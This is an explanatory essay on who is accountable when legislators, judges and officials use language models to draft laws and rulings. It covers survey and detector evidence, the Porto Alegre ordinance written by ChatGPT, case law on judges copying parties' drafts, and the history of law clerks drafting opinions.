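# Accountability for AI-assisted drafting of laws, rulings, regulations and institutional teachings

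## Authoritative documents and the use of AI to draft them

An authoritative document binds or instructs people because of the office or institution that issues it. Examples include statutes, court rulings, regulations and the official teachings of religious bodies. Since chatbots became widely available at the end of 2022, legislators, judges and civil servants have begun using them to help prepare such texts. This raises the question of who is accountable for official text that the people issuing it did not write.

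These texts get their force from whoever issues them. The UK's Theft Act 1968, which defines theft, binds people in England and Wales because Parliament passed it and the Queen gave her assent. Nobody would have to follow a law professor's definition, even if it were better. *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in American public schools, has force because the Supreme Court is the highest federal court. The US Transportation Department can require seat belts in new cars because Congress gave it the power to set safety standards. Catholics had reason to heed *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical (a letter of papal teaching) on wages and workers' associations, because Leo XIII was pope. No court enforces an encyclical, which is why the definition covers texts that instruct as well as texts that bind.

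The drafter of a text is the person or system that composes its words, and the adopter is the official or body whose vote, signature or approval gives it force. The two are often different. For example, specialist government lawyers write most British government bills, and law clerks, the junior lawyers who work for American judges, often write first drafts of opinions. A language model can now draft part or all of a text.

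### How a language model drafts, and why it invents sources

A language model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini writes by repeated prediction. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of numerical settings until it predicts the next word or fragment of a word well, and then train it further to follow instructions. When a user asks for an order denying a motion, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the draft is complete. This process does not involve looking anything up. Legal citations have a very regular form (two party names, a volume, a law report, a page and a year), which the model reproduces easily because it has processed huge numbers of them. The details of an obscure case, however, may occur only once or twice in the training text, too rarely for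 the model to learn them. The model still has to predict some name and number, so it produces plausible ones. The result is a fabricated authority, a source that looks real but does not exist.

Some tools search a legal database first and add the results to the text that the model continues, so the model can copy real citations. This makes fake cases rarer, but *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does less to prevent other errors, such as misdescribing what a real case decided. One judge who answered the paper's survey described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for its own version, in which ten of the eleven cited cases were fake. Another had heard from a colleague about an AI summary of a transcript that included a witness who never testified, even though the model had the transcript.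 These anecdotes date from 2025 or earlier and don't provide an error rate.

### Six steps of AI assistance

AI assistance means any use of a language model in preparing a text. The term is too broad to be very useful on its own, because it covers both a judge who asks a chatbot about a comma and a judge who asks it which party should win. The scale below orders uses by how much of the document's substance the model supplies.

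| Step | What the model does | A realistic task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rephrasing | Corrects, translates or rephrases a person's own text | A judge pastes in a finished paragraph and asks for plainer English |
| 2. Finding sources | Searches for relevant laws, cases or documents | A ministry lawyer asks for every earlier statute that defines "vehicle" |
| 3. Summarising the record | Condenses the material that the official must consider | An agency employee asks for a digest of 4,000 public comments on a proposed rule |
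| 4. Drafting from an outline | Turns a person's points into full text | A legislator lists five provisions and asks for a bill |
| 5. Drafting the reasons | Writes the justification for an outcome that a person has chosen | A judge decides that a motion fails and asks for an opinion explaining why |
| 6. Proposing the outcome | Recommends what to decide | A tribunal member uploads a case file and asks whether the appeal should succeed |

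Steps 4 and 5 are the easiest to confuse. At step 4 the person already has the content and the model writes the sentences, roughly as when a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write a city ordinance in 2023. At step 5 the person has only a conclusion, and the model produces the argument for it.

Real examples exist well up the scale. DSIT, the UK government's technology department, describes in a public record a tool called Parlex, which searches parliamentary history by meaning as well as by keyword and links each result to the original record (step 2). At the upper steps, Kolt (2026) observes in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents can already generate legislation, constitutions and texts resembling judicial opinions. *Judge AI* (2026) reports an experiment at step 6 in which a model decided, under nearly identical conditions, cases that a group of human judges had decided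 in earlier studies. The paper concludes that whether AI will replace judges may depend less on technical progress than on old disputes about what judging is.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) describes a loose group of lawyers, academics and judges who favour asking models to settle the meaning of contracts and statutes. A few of them would let models decide whole cases and write the opinions. The article rejects these proposals, arguing that models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers". It came out in January 2026, so it concerns models about a year older than today's, and the word "yet" leaves open the possibility that later models could be fit. The objection in *Judge AI* would still apply to better models, because they would not settle what judging is.

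The scale measures how much the model contributes, which is a poor guide to how much damage an error can do. A fake case found at step 2 can ruin a ruling, while a faithful draft at step 4 may do no harm. Users can also move along the scale without deciding to. Someone who asks for a tighter paragraph may get back one with a new argument in it, which takes them from step 1 to step 5.

### How common the practice is

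The best figures on judges come from Jaitley and colleagues, a team based at Northwestern University that included a sitting federal judge. They listed 1,738 active federal judges and drew 502 at random, in proportion to the numbers of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. In December 2025 they emailed them a short questionnaire, and 112 replied (22.3%). Of those, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their judicial work. Only 22.4% used one weekly or daily, while 19.6% did so monthly and 19.6% rarely. The AI features of Westlaw, a legal research database, had the most users (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%).

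Legal research was the most common task, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Few judges reported using AI on the wording of rulings and other court documents. Of the 110 who answered the question about tasks, three had used AI to edit documents filed in cases and two had used it to draft them. Two used it to "make decisions". Judges themselves therefore use AI mostly for steps 2 and 3, finding sources and digesting documents.

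Judges' staff may rely on AI more than the judges do. Judges reported more AI use by others in their chambers than by themselves for nearly every task, and some wrote that they did not know whether their staff used it. Of the judges, 24.1% had no official policy on staff use of AI, a third permitted it, 20.4% formally prohibited it and 17.6% discouraged it without a ban. A judge who has no policy and does not ask cannot say how much AI was used in a draft that arrives for signature.

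The survey's finding that 62% of judges use AI is uncertain. When asked about tasks, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just reported using a tool, so the share of users by that question is 49%. Chance variation in a sample this size could shift either figure by up to nine percentage points. The larger problem is that nearly four in five judges did not reply. The 69 known users are 14% of the 502 judges approached, and if every judge who did not reply also used AI, the share would be 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but although the judges were selected at random, they chose whether to answer, and an interest in AI or embarrassment about it could have biased the result in either direction. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to support any claim about them.

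Even so, ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows* reports that the survey's organisers believe it is the first to sample federal judges at random. The survey leaves out state judges, who outnumber federal ones, and judges in other countries. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports that Brazil's courts, which have an estimated backlog of 80 million cases, are increasingly using AI to process claims.

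To study AI use in legislatures, researchers have relied on AI-text detectors, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on British and Swedish parliamentary texts from before ChatGPT and on AI-written versions of them. They then ran it on 4,209 written statements to the UK Parliament and 13,565 motions (proposals by members) in the Swedish Parliament.

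| Texts | Flagged as a whole | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| UK statements, 2021 | 0.13% | 2.4% |
| UK statements, January to April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Swedish motions, 2025–26, to April | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The figures for 2021 and 2021–22 are error rates, since those texts predate ChatGPT. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* put the British count at 243 texts with AI-assisted passages out of about 4,200 over the whole period. If the detector kept wrongly flagging 2.4% of texts, about 100 of the 243 would be false alarms. The rise in 2026 and the Swedish rise are both too large to be explained by false alarms. Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for the names of chatbots and related words, and found none that disclosed AI use.

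Some British politicians already suspected their colleagues of using AI to write speeches. One Labour MP told PoliticsHome that he and his team play "ChatGPT Bingo" with colleagues' speeches, listening for the phrase "I rise to speak". The site counted 601 uses of the phrase in part of one year, compared with 227 in the same months of 2023. The increase is weak evidence of AI use, because MPs used the phrase long before chatbots existed and may copy it from one another.

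Executive bodies show less sign of AI drafting. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker part-funded their work, over 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government sources. It flagged almost nothing in 2021, but by April 2026 it flagged an average of 5% of the text in the American sources (margin of error 1% to 11%) and 7% in the Chinese ones (2% to 12%). *Military Review*, a US Army journal of essays, had the highest American score, 10%. AI-related documents in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, showed no sign of AI text, though that may change now that the US Transportation Department has planned to draft regulations with a model. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, scored 13%, but the sample mixes its binding rules with news and commentary,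 so the score does not show that a model drafted any rule.

An earlier measurement fits this pattern. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated that AI-assisted text made up 13.7% of United Nations press releases by the third quarter of 2024. Most of the text that detectors have flagged comes from press releases, essays, motions, ministers' statements and similar documents, which are related to authoritative documents but are not authoritative themselves. Detectors also respond only to wording, so they miss cases where an official lets a model find the sources, summarise the file or propose the outcome, and then types the text personally. The only evidence of AI use in steps 2, 3 and 6 is what people admit to.

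The papers that courts receive are changing faster than the rulings. *Pro Se Automation* examined a random sample of 1,600 complaints filed in US federal courts and found that the share flagged as AI-written rose from essentially zero to more than 18% in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in over a third of 2026 civil suits in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection. A judge who summarises such filings with AI is using one model to summarise the output of another. By late 2025, courts around the world had written an estimated 712 decisions about invented material in court cases, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports, and most of these concern filings by lawyers and litigants. Nobody has a comparable count for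 rulings. Two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew faulty orders in 2025 after staff had used AI on them, but the federal courts' administrative office told the Senate that it does not systematically track such incidents, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog.

### Another kind of help?

Officials have long had help with writing, and there is a simple argument for treating a language model the same way as other drafters. A judge is still accountable for a ruling that a clerk drafted, and a statute is still binding if government lawyers wrote it. In each case, the adopter read the text, approved it and answers for it. If that is enough when the drafter is a person, using a model should change only how carefully the adopter needs to check the text.

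The case against starts from the idea that accountability requires someone to explain their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. A clerk can explain why a draft relies on a particular case, and can lose the job if the case does not exist. Nobody can discipline a model, and an adopter who relied on one may have no better explanation than that the text looked right. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicted that AI would make judicial opinions cheaper, more plentiful and often less deliberative. A clerk who drafts the reasons has to work through them, but at step 5 it is possible that nobody has done so.

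AI drafting may be just another kind of help, or it may change who is answerable for the text. Much depends on how far the old arrangement for accountability relied on the unstated assumption that a person wrote the first draft.

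## Writing a text and giving it force

In May 2022 a draft of the US Supreme Court opinion ending the constitutional right to abortion leaked to the press. The draft had no legal force because the Court had not adopted it. About seven weeks later five justices issued an opinion with largely the same wording, which allowed states to ban abortion.

Different kinds of document gain force through different acts. A British bill is voted on in both Houses of Parliament, and no member has to show that they have read it. An American agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, consider them and explain its final version, which a senior official then signs. A trial judge's ruling takes effect once the judge signs it and the court enters it in its records, while an appeals court needs a majority of its judges to agree. None of these procedures includes a check on who wrote the text.

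### The argument that adoption is enough

The simple argument for treating a model like any other drafter, the adoption argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An official text gets its force from the adopter's office and the procedure the adopter follows.
2. An adopter who approves a text makes it their own.
3. Adopters approve AI drafts in the same way as any other draft.
4. So AI drafting raises no new problem.

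The premise about office and procedure is the hardest to dispute. Balganesh's *Authoring the Law* uses it to explain why nobody can own the copyright in American law. Copyright begins by identifying the person who created a work, whereas a statute or ruling gets its force from an impersonal process. Readers may care whether Oliver Wendell Holmes or an obscure judge wrote an opinion, but its status as law is the same. Private organisations already write some law, such as building codes that cities and states then enact. In a 1980 case over one such code, a US appeals court called citizens the law's authors "regardless of who actually drafts the provisions".

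Rabanos and Spaić (2026) use an extreme thought experiment in *The Death of the Legal Author*. A tribe without laws finds a book of rules, reads it, and decides at a meeting to live by it. One member later discovers that the text came from a thousand cats walking on typewriters, and that a person had collected whatever looked sensible. Rabanos and Spaić think the book is law anyway, because the tribe uses it as law. That seems right, but the tribe had read and discussed the book before adopting it. The example would be much less persuasive if they had adopted it without reading it.

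Adopters can make a text "their own" in two senses. In the weaker sense, they only become answerable for it, as a person who signs a contract without reading it is generally bound by it. For example, Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold prepared a 2023 bill on AI with ChatGPT, and one clause attributed any errors to the bill's "human authors" and not to the model. In the stronger sense, a text is the adopter's own only if it expresses their judgement. A signature always makes the adopter answerable, but it shows judgement only if the adopter has read the text and is able to assess it.

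Many adopters fall short of this even without AI. Legislators vote for long bills they have not read, on subjects they do not understand, because they trust the sponsor, a committee or their party. This is a reasonable division of labour as long as somebody in the chain has thought about each provision and can explain it to the others. With an AI draft, everyone in the chain may assume that somebody else has thought the provisions through.

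### Judges who copied a party's draft

Appeal courts have had to decide how much of a judgment must be the judge's own, because judges sometimes sign reasons that one of the parties wrote. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). A woman had sued a city in North Carolina for refusing her a management job because of her sex. Quimbee's case summary, *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, recounts that after a two-day trial the judge issued a short memorandum in her favour and only then sought fuller proposed findings from the lawyers. An appeals court reversed the decision, and the Supreme Court restored it. The justices criticised judges who copy the winner's findings word for word, but held that such findings are still the court's own and that appeal courts should review them no more strictly than others. This resembles step 5 on the scale of AI assistance,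 since the judge had chosen the outcome before anyone else wrote out the reasons.

The English case *Crinion v. IG Markets* (2013) involved heavier copying. A father and son from Dublin lost a dispute over trading losses, and "almost all" of the judgment came from the closing submissions of the other side's counsel, according to The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses*. New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013) reports the Court of Appeal's view that a judge may make extensive use of counsel's text, with acknowledgement, even for the reasoning that decides the case. The judge must, however, make clear that they considered the opposing arguments and exercised independent judgement. The court dismissed the Crinions' appeal but condemned the appearance that the judge had not engaged with the losing side, as UK Human Rights Blog's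 *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013) explains.

A Canadian trial judge awarded $4 million to a boy who had suffered brain damage at birth, and to his mother. ABlawg, a blog of the University of Calgary's law faculty, counted 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs as copied almost word for word from the family's written submissions, 40 as the judge's own words and seven as a mix. Two of the three judges who heard the first appeal thought that copying on this scale was enough to rebut the presumption that the judge had examined the evidence independently. All nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013). Double Aspect's *What They Said* (2013) notes that they did not consider wholesale copying "good practice". But they held that a judgment should be set aside only if a reasonable person would conclude that the judge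 did not put their mind to the issues and decide them independently and impartially.

ABlawg (2012) reports that in November 2012 Alberta's Court of Appeal sent back judgments that consisted of passages pasted from both sides' written arguments, so that the parties could have "a proper adjudication". In *Justice Shortchanged*, Chong finds the *Crinion* approach too lenient. He argues that judges should have an ethical duty to write responsibly, because a litigant who reads the opponent's prose in the judgment has good reason to resent it, even if the judge acknowledges the source.

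These cases partly support the adoption argument. Judges may sign words that somebody else composed, provided they decided the case themselves. But appeal courts have to infer that mostly from the judgment, and AI drafting weakens the inference. The Crinions could compare the judgment with counsel's submissions and mark the borrowed passages, but a litigant whose judge used a chatbot has no second document to compare. Courts are also reassured when a judgment's reasons address the loser's arguments. According to Employment Cases Update's *Nawaz v BG Consulting Group Ltd* (2018), this was why a 2017 appeal failed even though the employment tribunal had copied about a quarter of its judgment. A model can address the loser's arguments whichever side wins, and whether or not the judge has thought about them.

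By the time a judge copies a party's submissions, opposing counsel has also attacked them, and the lawyer who wrote them can face sanctions for inventing a case. Nobody has attacked a draft that a judge generates with a model in chambers. But a model that works from both parties' submissions has no client, and it might state the loser's case more fairly than the winner's lawyer would. A judge who checked such a draft carefully could treat the loser better than one who pasted in the winner's arguments.

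### The Porto Alegre ordinance

Legislators don't have to give reasons for their votes, so the adoption argument should work best for them. The clearest test so far comes from Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of 1.3 million people. In June 2023, residents were complaining to Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, that the water department had charged them for replacing stolen meters. He asked ChatGPT in one sentence for a bill to ban the charge. The reply had eight articles and a statement of reasons, and his office filed it unchanged on 7 June, according to a record from the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, the city council. The statement of reasons broke off in mid-sentence because the model had reached its length limit. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Rosário didn't notice until the council's drafting office told him. His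 office went back to ChatGPT for a complete version.

Jeantet and Savarese (2023), in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, reported that Rosário presented the text to his colleagues "without making a single change". The drafting office did change it, recasting the eight articles as an amendment to a 1987 law. The table compares ChatGPT's main provisions with the Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023), the law as the mayor signed it. Both columns are condensed translations.

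| ChatGPT's draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|
| The department may not charge the property owner for replacing a stolen meter | The department may not charge the user of the service |
| The department replaces the meter and pays for it | The department bears all the costs of installing and maintaining the new meter |
| The department must replace the meter within 30 days of the report | Same |
| If it misses the deadline, the owner pays no water bills for the period without a meter | If it misses the deadline, it may not charge for periods without metering |
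| It may charge an owner whose proven negligence led to the theft | It may charge only where the user's negligence is proven |
| It may issue further rules to apply the law | Deleted |

Some of these edits affect what the law does. For example, a tenant who pays the water bill is a user but not an owner. Still, nearly all the substance came from ChatGPT, including two provisions that had never occurred to Rosário, the 30-day deadline and the exemption from bills. The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT* reports this from his interview with The Washington Post. The request was to write up one idea (step 4), but the model also added policy and wrote the reasons for it.

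Rosário did make the exemption his own in the stronger sense: he read it, thought it a good idea and kept it, as he told a Brazilian news site, "even though it wasn't mine". The same can't be said of the statement of reasons, which appears over his name in the bill as filed, *Projeto de Lei Complementar* (Rosário, 2023). Its last paragraph opens with a grammatical slip, roughly "With the this bill". ChatGPT's version had "With the this law", so somebody changed the noun and left the mistake. More seriously, the statement presents the security of the meter as the water department's responsibility. In the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23* (2023), the council's chief lawyer pointed out that this responsibility normally falls on the user, who has a duty to look after the equipment, though a law could transfer it. ChatGPT had described as existing law a responsibility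 that the bill would have to create.

The lawyer's opinion covered only legal questions and expressly left the merits to the councillors. The council's constitution and justice committee approved the bill by seven votes to none, with Rosário voting in favour. The Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer CCJ* (2023) shows that the committee also looked only at the council's powers and procedure. Other committees examined the bill too, and in October all 36 councillors voted for it. No later stage changed the wording of the drafting office's articles. Limited checks like these are sensible when a sponsor has already worked through the merits. Rosário said that the normal process would have meant days of discussion with his staff and legal sources. ChatGPT spared him those discussions, in which a sponsor would also learn why each provision is there and what is wrong with it.

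Rosário deliberately did not tell his 35 colleagues about ChatGPT until six days after the law took effect. If he had told them, he said, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote", and it would be unfair to residents to lose a good law for that reason. The council president, Hamilton Sossmeier, called the episode a "dangerous precedent" but admitted that no law forbade it. He later said he had changed his mind because the practice was going to become a trend.

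The vote gave the ordinance legal force. The councillors had the power to pass it, they followed the procedure, and no rule required Rosário to disclose how he had written it. He could argue that he hid only the text's origin. Every councillor had the full wording, which takes about a minute to read, so their votes probably did express agreement with its content. He pointed out that councillors often copy laws from other cities, and argued that ChatGPT does much the same with laws already on the internet.

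That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a law copied from another city has a history. Councillors there debated it and residents have lived with it, so a colleague can find out whether it worked. ChatGPT's draft had no such history, and the model had not looked up any particular law. Readers use the origin of a text to judge how closely to check it, and Rosário himself said his colleagues would have acted differently had they known. They may have been prejudiced against AI, but it was up to them to decide how much its use mattered. Their approval of the text did not make up for the secrecy, because they could not approve a method they knew nothing about.

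Adopters therefore approve AI drafts through the same formal steps as other drafts, but much of what normally comes before those steps is different. The adoption argument shows that a law written by ChatGPT can be valid and that the people who pass it are accountable for it, but not that any of them has thought about its provisions. A unanimous vote on a long technical bill would be much weaker evidence of such thought than it was in Porto Alegre.

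### What the legislature intended

When a statute is unclear, judges often ask what the legislature intended. Suppose Porto Alegre's water department takes 40 days to replace a stolen meter. The law bars it from charging for "periods without metering" when it misses the 30-day deadline. Read literally, this gives the user 40 free days. But if the exemption is a penalty for delay, ten free days would make more sense. Rosário hadn't thought of the exemption until he read ChatGPT's draft, so it is unclear whose intention a judge should look for.

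Rabanos and Spaić distinguish three intentions a lawmaker may have. A type intention is the intention to make a law, a token intention is the intention to make this law with this content, and a causal intention is the intention to change how people behave. They conclude that in Porto Alegre, Rosário's prompt supplied the type and causal intentions, but nobody had a token intention for the words ChatGPT generated. This is a problem for legal philosophers such as Joseph Raz, who held that making law requires an intention to make that very law and that interpreters should look for that intention. On a strict version of his view, parts of the ordinance might not count as law, although the city enforces it like any other. Rabanos and Spaić take such cases as a reason to drop the requirement. In their view, a text is law if the community uses it as law, and its readers give it meaning.

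A less drastic reply predates ChatGPT. The legal philosopher Francesca Poggi, whose 2020 book Rabanos and Spaić discuss, argues that members of a legislature share only one relevant intention, which is to take part in a procedure and accept the resulting text as law. They do not share an intention about what the text means. Thirty-six councillors who vote for a bill may understand it in several ways, and some may not have considered the point in dispute. If the relevant intention is the one members have when they vote, it is present whether a lawyer, a lobbyist or a model chose the words.

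Poggi's reply answers the question of validity well. It also suggests that AI exposes an old fiction more than it creates a new problem, because the single meaning that judges attribute to a legislature often never existed in anyone's head. Rosário's case complicates this a little, since he came to intend the exemption when he read it and decided to keep it. Rabanos and Spaić allow that a person's review of AI text may be enough for lawmaking. Sponsors can therefore supply some of the missing intention afterwards by reading the text closely, but not if they file it unread.

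Interpreting the law remains harder. Judges who want to know a law's purpose often consult the documents that accompanied it because they assume these record somebody's thinking. According to the statement of reasons in Porto Alegre, if the department misses the deadline, it is fair to exempt the owner from water bills "during this period", which could mean the whole time without a meter or only the delay. ChatGPT wrote that sentence too, so it is not evidence of what any councillor meant. The council's lawyer and the constitution committee did not discuss the point in their opinions. A judge would have to decide between a ten-day and a forty-day exemption from the law's wording and what a sensible legislature would have wanted.

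## Law clerks and AI drafters compared

For generations, American judges have signed opinions that their clerks drafted, and those rulings are no less valid for it. This practice is therefore the best precedent for the view that a judge may sign a model's draft. How far the precedent applies depends on why clerk drafting is acceptable and how many of those reasons also apply to software.

### How clerks came to write first drafts

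Horace Gray, who joined the Supreme Court in 1882, hired a young Harvard law graduate as his assistant and paid him out of his own pocket. Gray's clerks debated cases with him before the hearing, did legal research and prepared first drafts of opinions, according to *The Hiring, Utilization, and Influence of Law Clerks* (Oldfather and Peppers, 2015). Clerks have therefore drafted opinions since the job began, but it took decades for this to become normal. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Court Officers and Staff*, Congress paid for a stenographer for each justice from 1886, legally trained clerks from 1919, clerks for appeals judges from 1930 and a few clerks for trial judges from 1936. Most early clerks researched the law, checked citations and ran errands. *Judicial Ghostwriting* (Rosenthal and Yoon, 2011) opens with Justice Louis Brandeis's remark that the public respected the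 justices because they were "almost the only people in Washington who do their own work".

From the 1950s, clerks took on more of the legal work, including drafting. William Rehnquist, who sat on the Supreme Court from 1972 to 2005, confirmed that his clerks wrote the first draft in almost all his cases, and that some drafts were "relatively unchanged" when they came out. *Inside Judicial Chambers* (Peppers, Giles and Tainer-Parkins, 2008) reports that trial judges alone employed 2,075 full-time clerks by about 2007. Most clerks are recent graduates who stay for a year or two.

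Judges handle clerks' drafts differently. Lat (2016), in *How Should a Judge Be*, describes interviews with 75 federal appeals judges by the law professor Mitu Gulati and the judge Richard Posner, who found three kinds of judge. Editing judges, whom they call standard, guide the clerk and revise the clerk's draft. Authoring judges write the opinion themselves, and delegating judges leave more of the work to clerks. Some editing judges rewrite heavily, while others change very little.

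### Measuring who wrote an opinion

Judges seldom disclose who drafted an opinion. Dane (2020), in *Law Clerks*, treats drafting by clerks as close to an open secret. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of clerks' writing in the opinions themselves, using stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. Most of them count function words such as "the", "with" and "not", which a writer uses at a fairly steady rate whatever the subject.

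Wahlbeck, Spriggs and Sigelman (2002), in *Ghostwriters on the court*, examined first drafts that two justices circulated in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1985 term. Thurgood Marshall reputedly left most of the writing to his clerks, while Lewis Powell's procedures called for him and several clerks to work on each opinion. The clerks' individual styles showed up in both sets of drafts, but more clearly in Marshall's. They were also easier to detect in separate opinions, such as dissents, than in majority opinions.

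Rosenthal and Yoon tried to cover the whole history of the Court. They reasoned that a justice who writes alone should use function words at much the same rate in every opinion, whereas a justice with a changing team of clerks should vary more. For each justice they counted 63 function words in every majority opinion and worked out how many of each word to expect if the justice always used it at the same rate. Their variability score, V, is

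V = [sum of (actual count − expected count)² ÷ expected count] ÷ [63 × (number of opinions − 1)]

where the sum runs over all the words and opinions. A justice whose rates never changed would score about 1. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in longhand, scored 1.78, and Sandra Day O'Connor had the highest score among recent justices, 3.85. The score for the Court as a whole rose from 2.66 in 1910–21 to 3.59 in 2005–09. As a check, Rosenthal and Yoon scored Posner and Frank Easterbrook, two appeals judges known to write their own opinions, and both came out lower than any justice then on the Court. They concluded that the justices were relying more and more on their clerks, though they accepted that nobody could verify the scores as a measure of this.

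The formula does not correct for the length of the opinions. Suppose a judge uses "the" for 7% of the words in one opinion and 6% in another. In opinions of 500 words the counts are 35 and 30, a difference that could easily be chance. In opinions of 5,000 words they are 350 and 300, and the same difference in habit adds ten times as much to the score. The part of V above 1 therefore grows with the length of the opinions even if the writer's habits stay the same. Dividing that part by the average length gives a rough correction.

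| Judge | Who wrote the drafts, by reputation or admission | Average words | V | (V − 1) per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Blackmun | Largely clerks | 4,353 | 3.70 | 0.62 |
| William Rehnquist | Clerks, in almost all cases | 3,458 | 3.01 | 0.58 |
| John Paul Stevens | The justice | 4,231 | 3.30 | 0.54 |
| Antonin Scalia | The justice | 4,317 | 3.08 | 0.48 |
| William O. Douglas | The justice | 2,069 | 2.53 | 0.74 |
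| Richard Posner | The judge | 2,714 | 2.60 | 0.59 |
| Frank Easterbrook | The judge | 2,400 | 2.42 | 0.59 |

Even the raw scores fit the judges' reputations imperfectly, since Rehnquist scored lower than Stevens. The corrected scores in the last column do not separate the judges who delegated from those who did not. The average opinion also grew from 2,051 words in the first period to 4,261 in the last, which is enough to account for the whole rise in V. The correction is crude, because it assumes that a writer's habits vary as much in long opinions as in short ones. Justices did come to delegate more, but their own and their clerks' admissions are better evidence of this than the scores.

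Only one of these studies could test its predictions against confirmed authorship. Easterbrook writes his own opinions, except that he lets each clerk draft one, usually near the end of the clerk's year. He agreed to identify the clerk-drafted opinions for Bodwin, Rosenthal and Yoon once they had made their predictions for *A Statistical Approach to Judicial Authorship* (2012). They combined four measures (function words, rare words, punctuation and patterns among the 100 most common words) to rank each year's opinions from most to least suspicious. When they added an opinion by another judge of the same court, it ranked on average at the 26th percentile, compared with the 50th expected from guessing. The clerks' drafts averaged the 45th. Retraining the method on known clerk drafts from half of the years improved the result for the other years only to the 40th, which could be chance.

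After a year's practice with a judge who edits heavily, clerks can thus sound almost exactly like the judge. Bodwin and colleagues stress that they measured style, not substance. Similar wording cannot show who thought of the reasons or whether the judge tested them. In *Lifting the American Supreme Court Veil* (2025), Avraham, Sharan and colleagues trained AI on work from 17 justices and used it to estimate which justice was behind each of the Court's unsigned opinions. Even a correct estimate would identify only the justice's chambers, not the person who drafted the opinion. AI models make style even weaker evidence of authorship. Empirical SCOTUS's *Mirroring the Justices’ Styles* (2024) notes that writing software can already copy a particular judge's style.

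### Old complaints and the usual defence

Concerns about law clerks long predate chatbots. The main complaint is that judges have given up personal responsibility for their work. The New York Sun's *Clerks Acquire More Influence Over Supreme Court* summarises a book by two political scientists, Artemus Ward and David Weiden, who drew on questionnaires from 160 respondents. They argued that "voting and editing largely defines the role of a Supreme Court justice" and that clerks supply the raw material. A related complaint is that clerks have influence without being appointed by a president or confirmed by the Senate. Rehnquist made a version of it in 1957, soon after his own clerkship, arguing that mostly left-leaning clerks swayed the justices.

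Critics also blame clerks for longer and blander opinions. The evidence on length is mixed. Rosenthal and Yoon cite an earlier study concluding that clerks may have contributed to the growth of majority opinions but were not the driving force. Blandness is partly a matter of taste, but sameness can be measured. Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore (2016), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Writing Style on the U.S. Supreme Court*, found a "style of the time", with justices writing more like their contemporaries than like justices from other periods. Clerks with similar training could explain this, but so could word processors, legal databases or changing fashion.

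The usual defence is that the judge decides the case, edits the draft and signs it. Lat's essay, whose subtitle defends "the judge as CEO", treats this as good management. Delegating the writing also leaves judges more time to read the evidence. Parties filed about 348,000 civil and criminal cases in the federal trial courts in the year to September 2006, or roughly 360 for each active or semi-retired judge. Rehnquist, who had become a judge who delegated, gave the most demanding version of the defence, saying a justice must keep "control not merely of the outcome of the case, but of the explanation". Under that condition, a judge could not sign a draft at step 5 of the scale of AI assistance, where someone else supplies the reasons, without making those reasons their own.

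Rehnquist's standard applies to any drafter. But judges can meet it with clerks partly because of what clerks are like and how chambers work.

### Would a model qualify as a clerk?

Judges choose their clerks, instruct them and discuss cases with them. Clerks have professional duties and can explain their drafts, and different judges have different clerks. A language model meets some of these conditions but not others, and it does better than a person on a few points.

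**Selection.** Peppers and colleagues sent a survey to about 956 federal trial judges in 2006, and 311 replied. More than 85% considered an applicant's class rank when hiring short-term clerks, and about as many considered personality. Political ideology came last. A judge cannot interview a model to assess its character, and may not choose the model, since it may come with a research database the court already pays for. The vendor can also replace it with a new version. But Re points out that courts could test AI tools for bias in ways that would be impossible with people. A court could give a model the same case a thousand times, varying only the parties' names, and see whether the answer changes.

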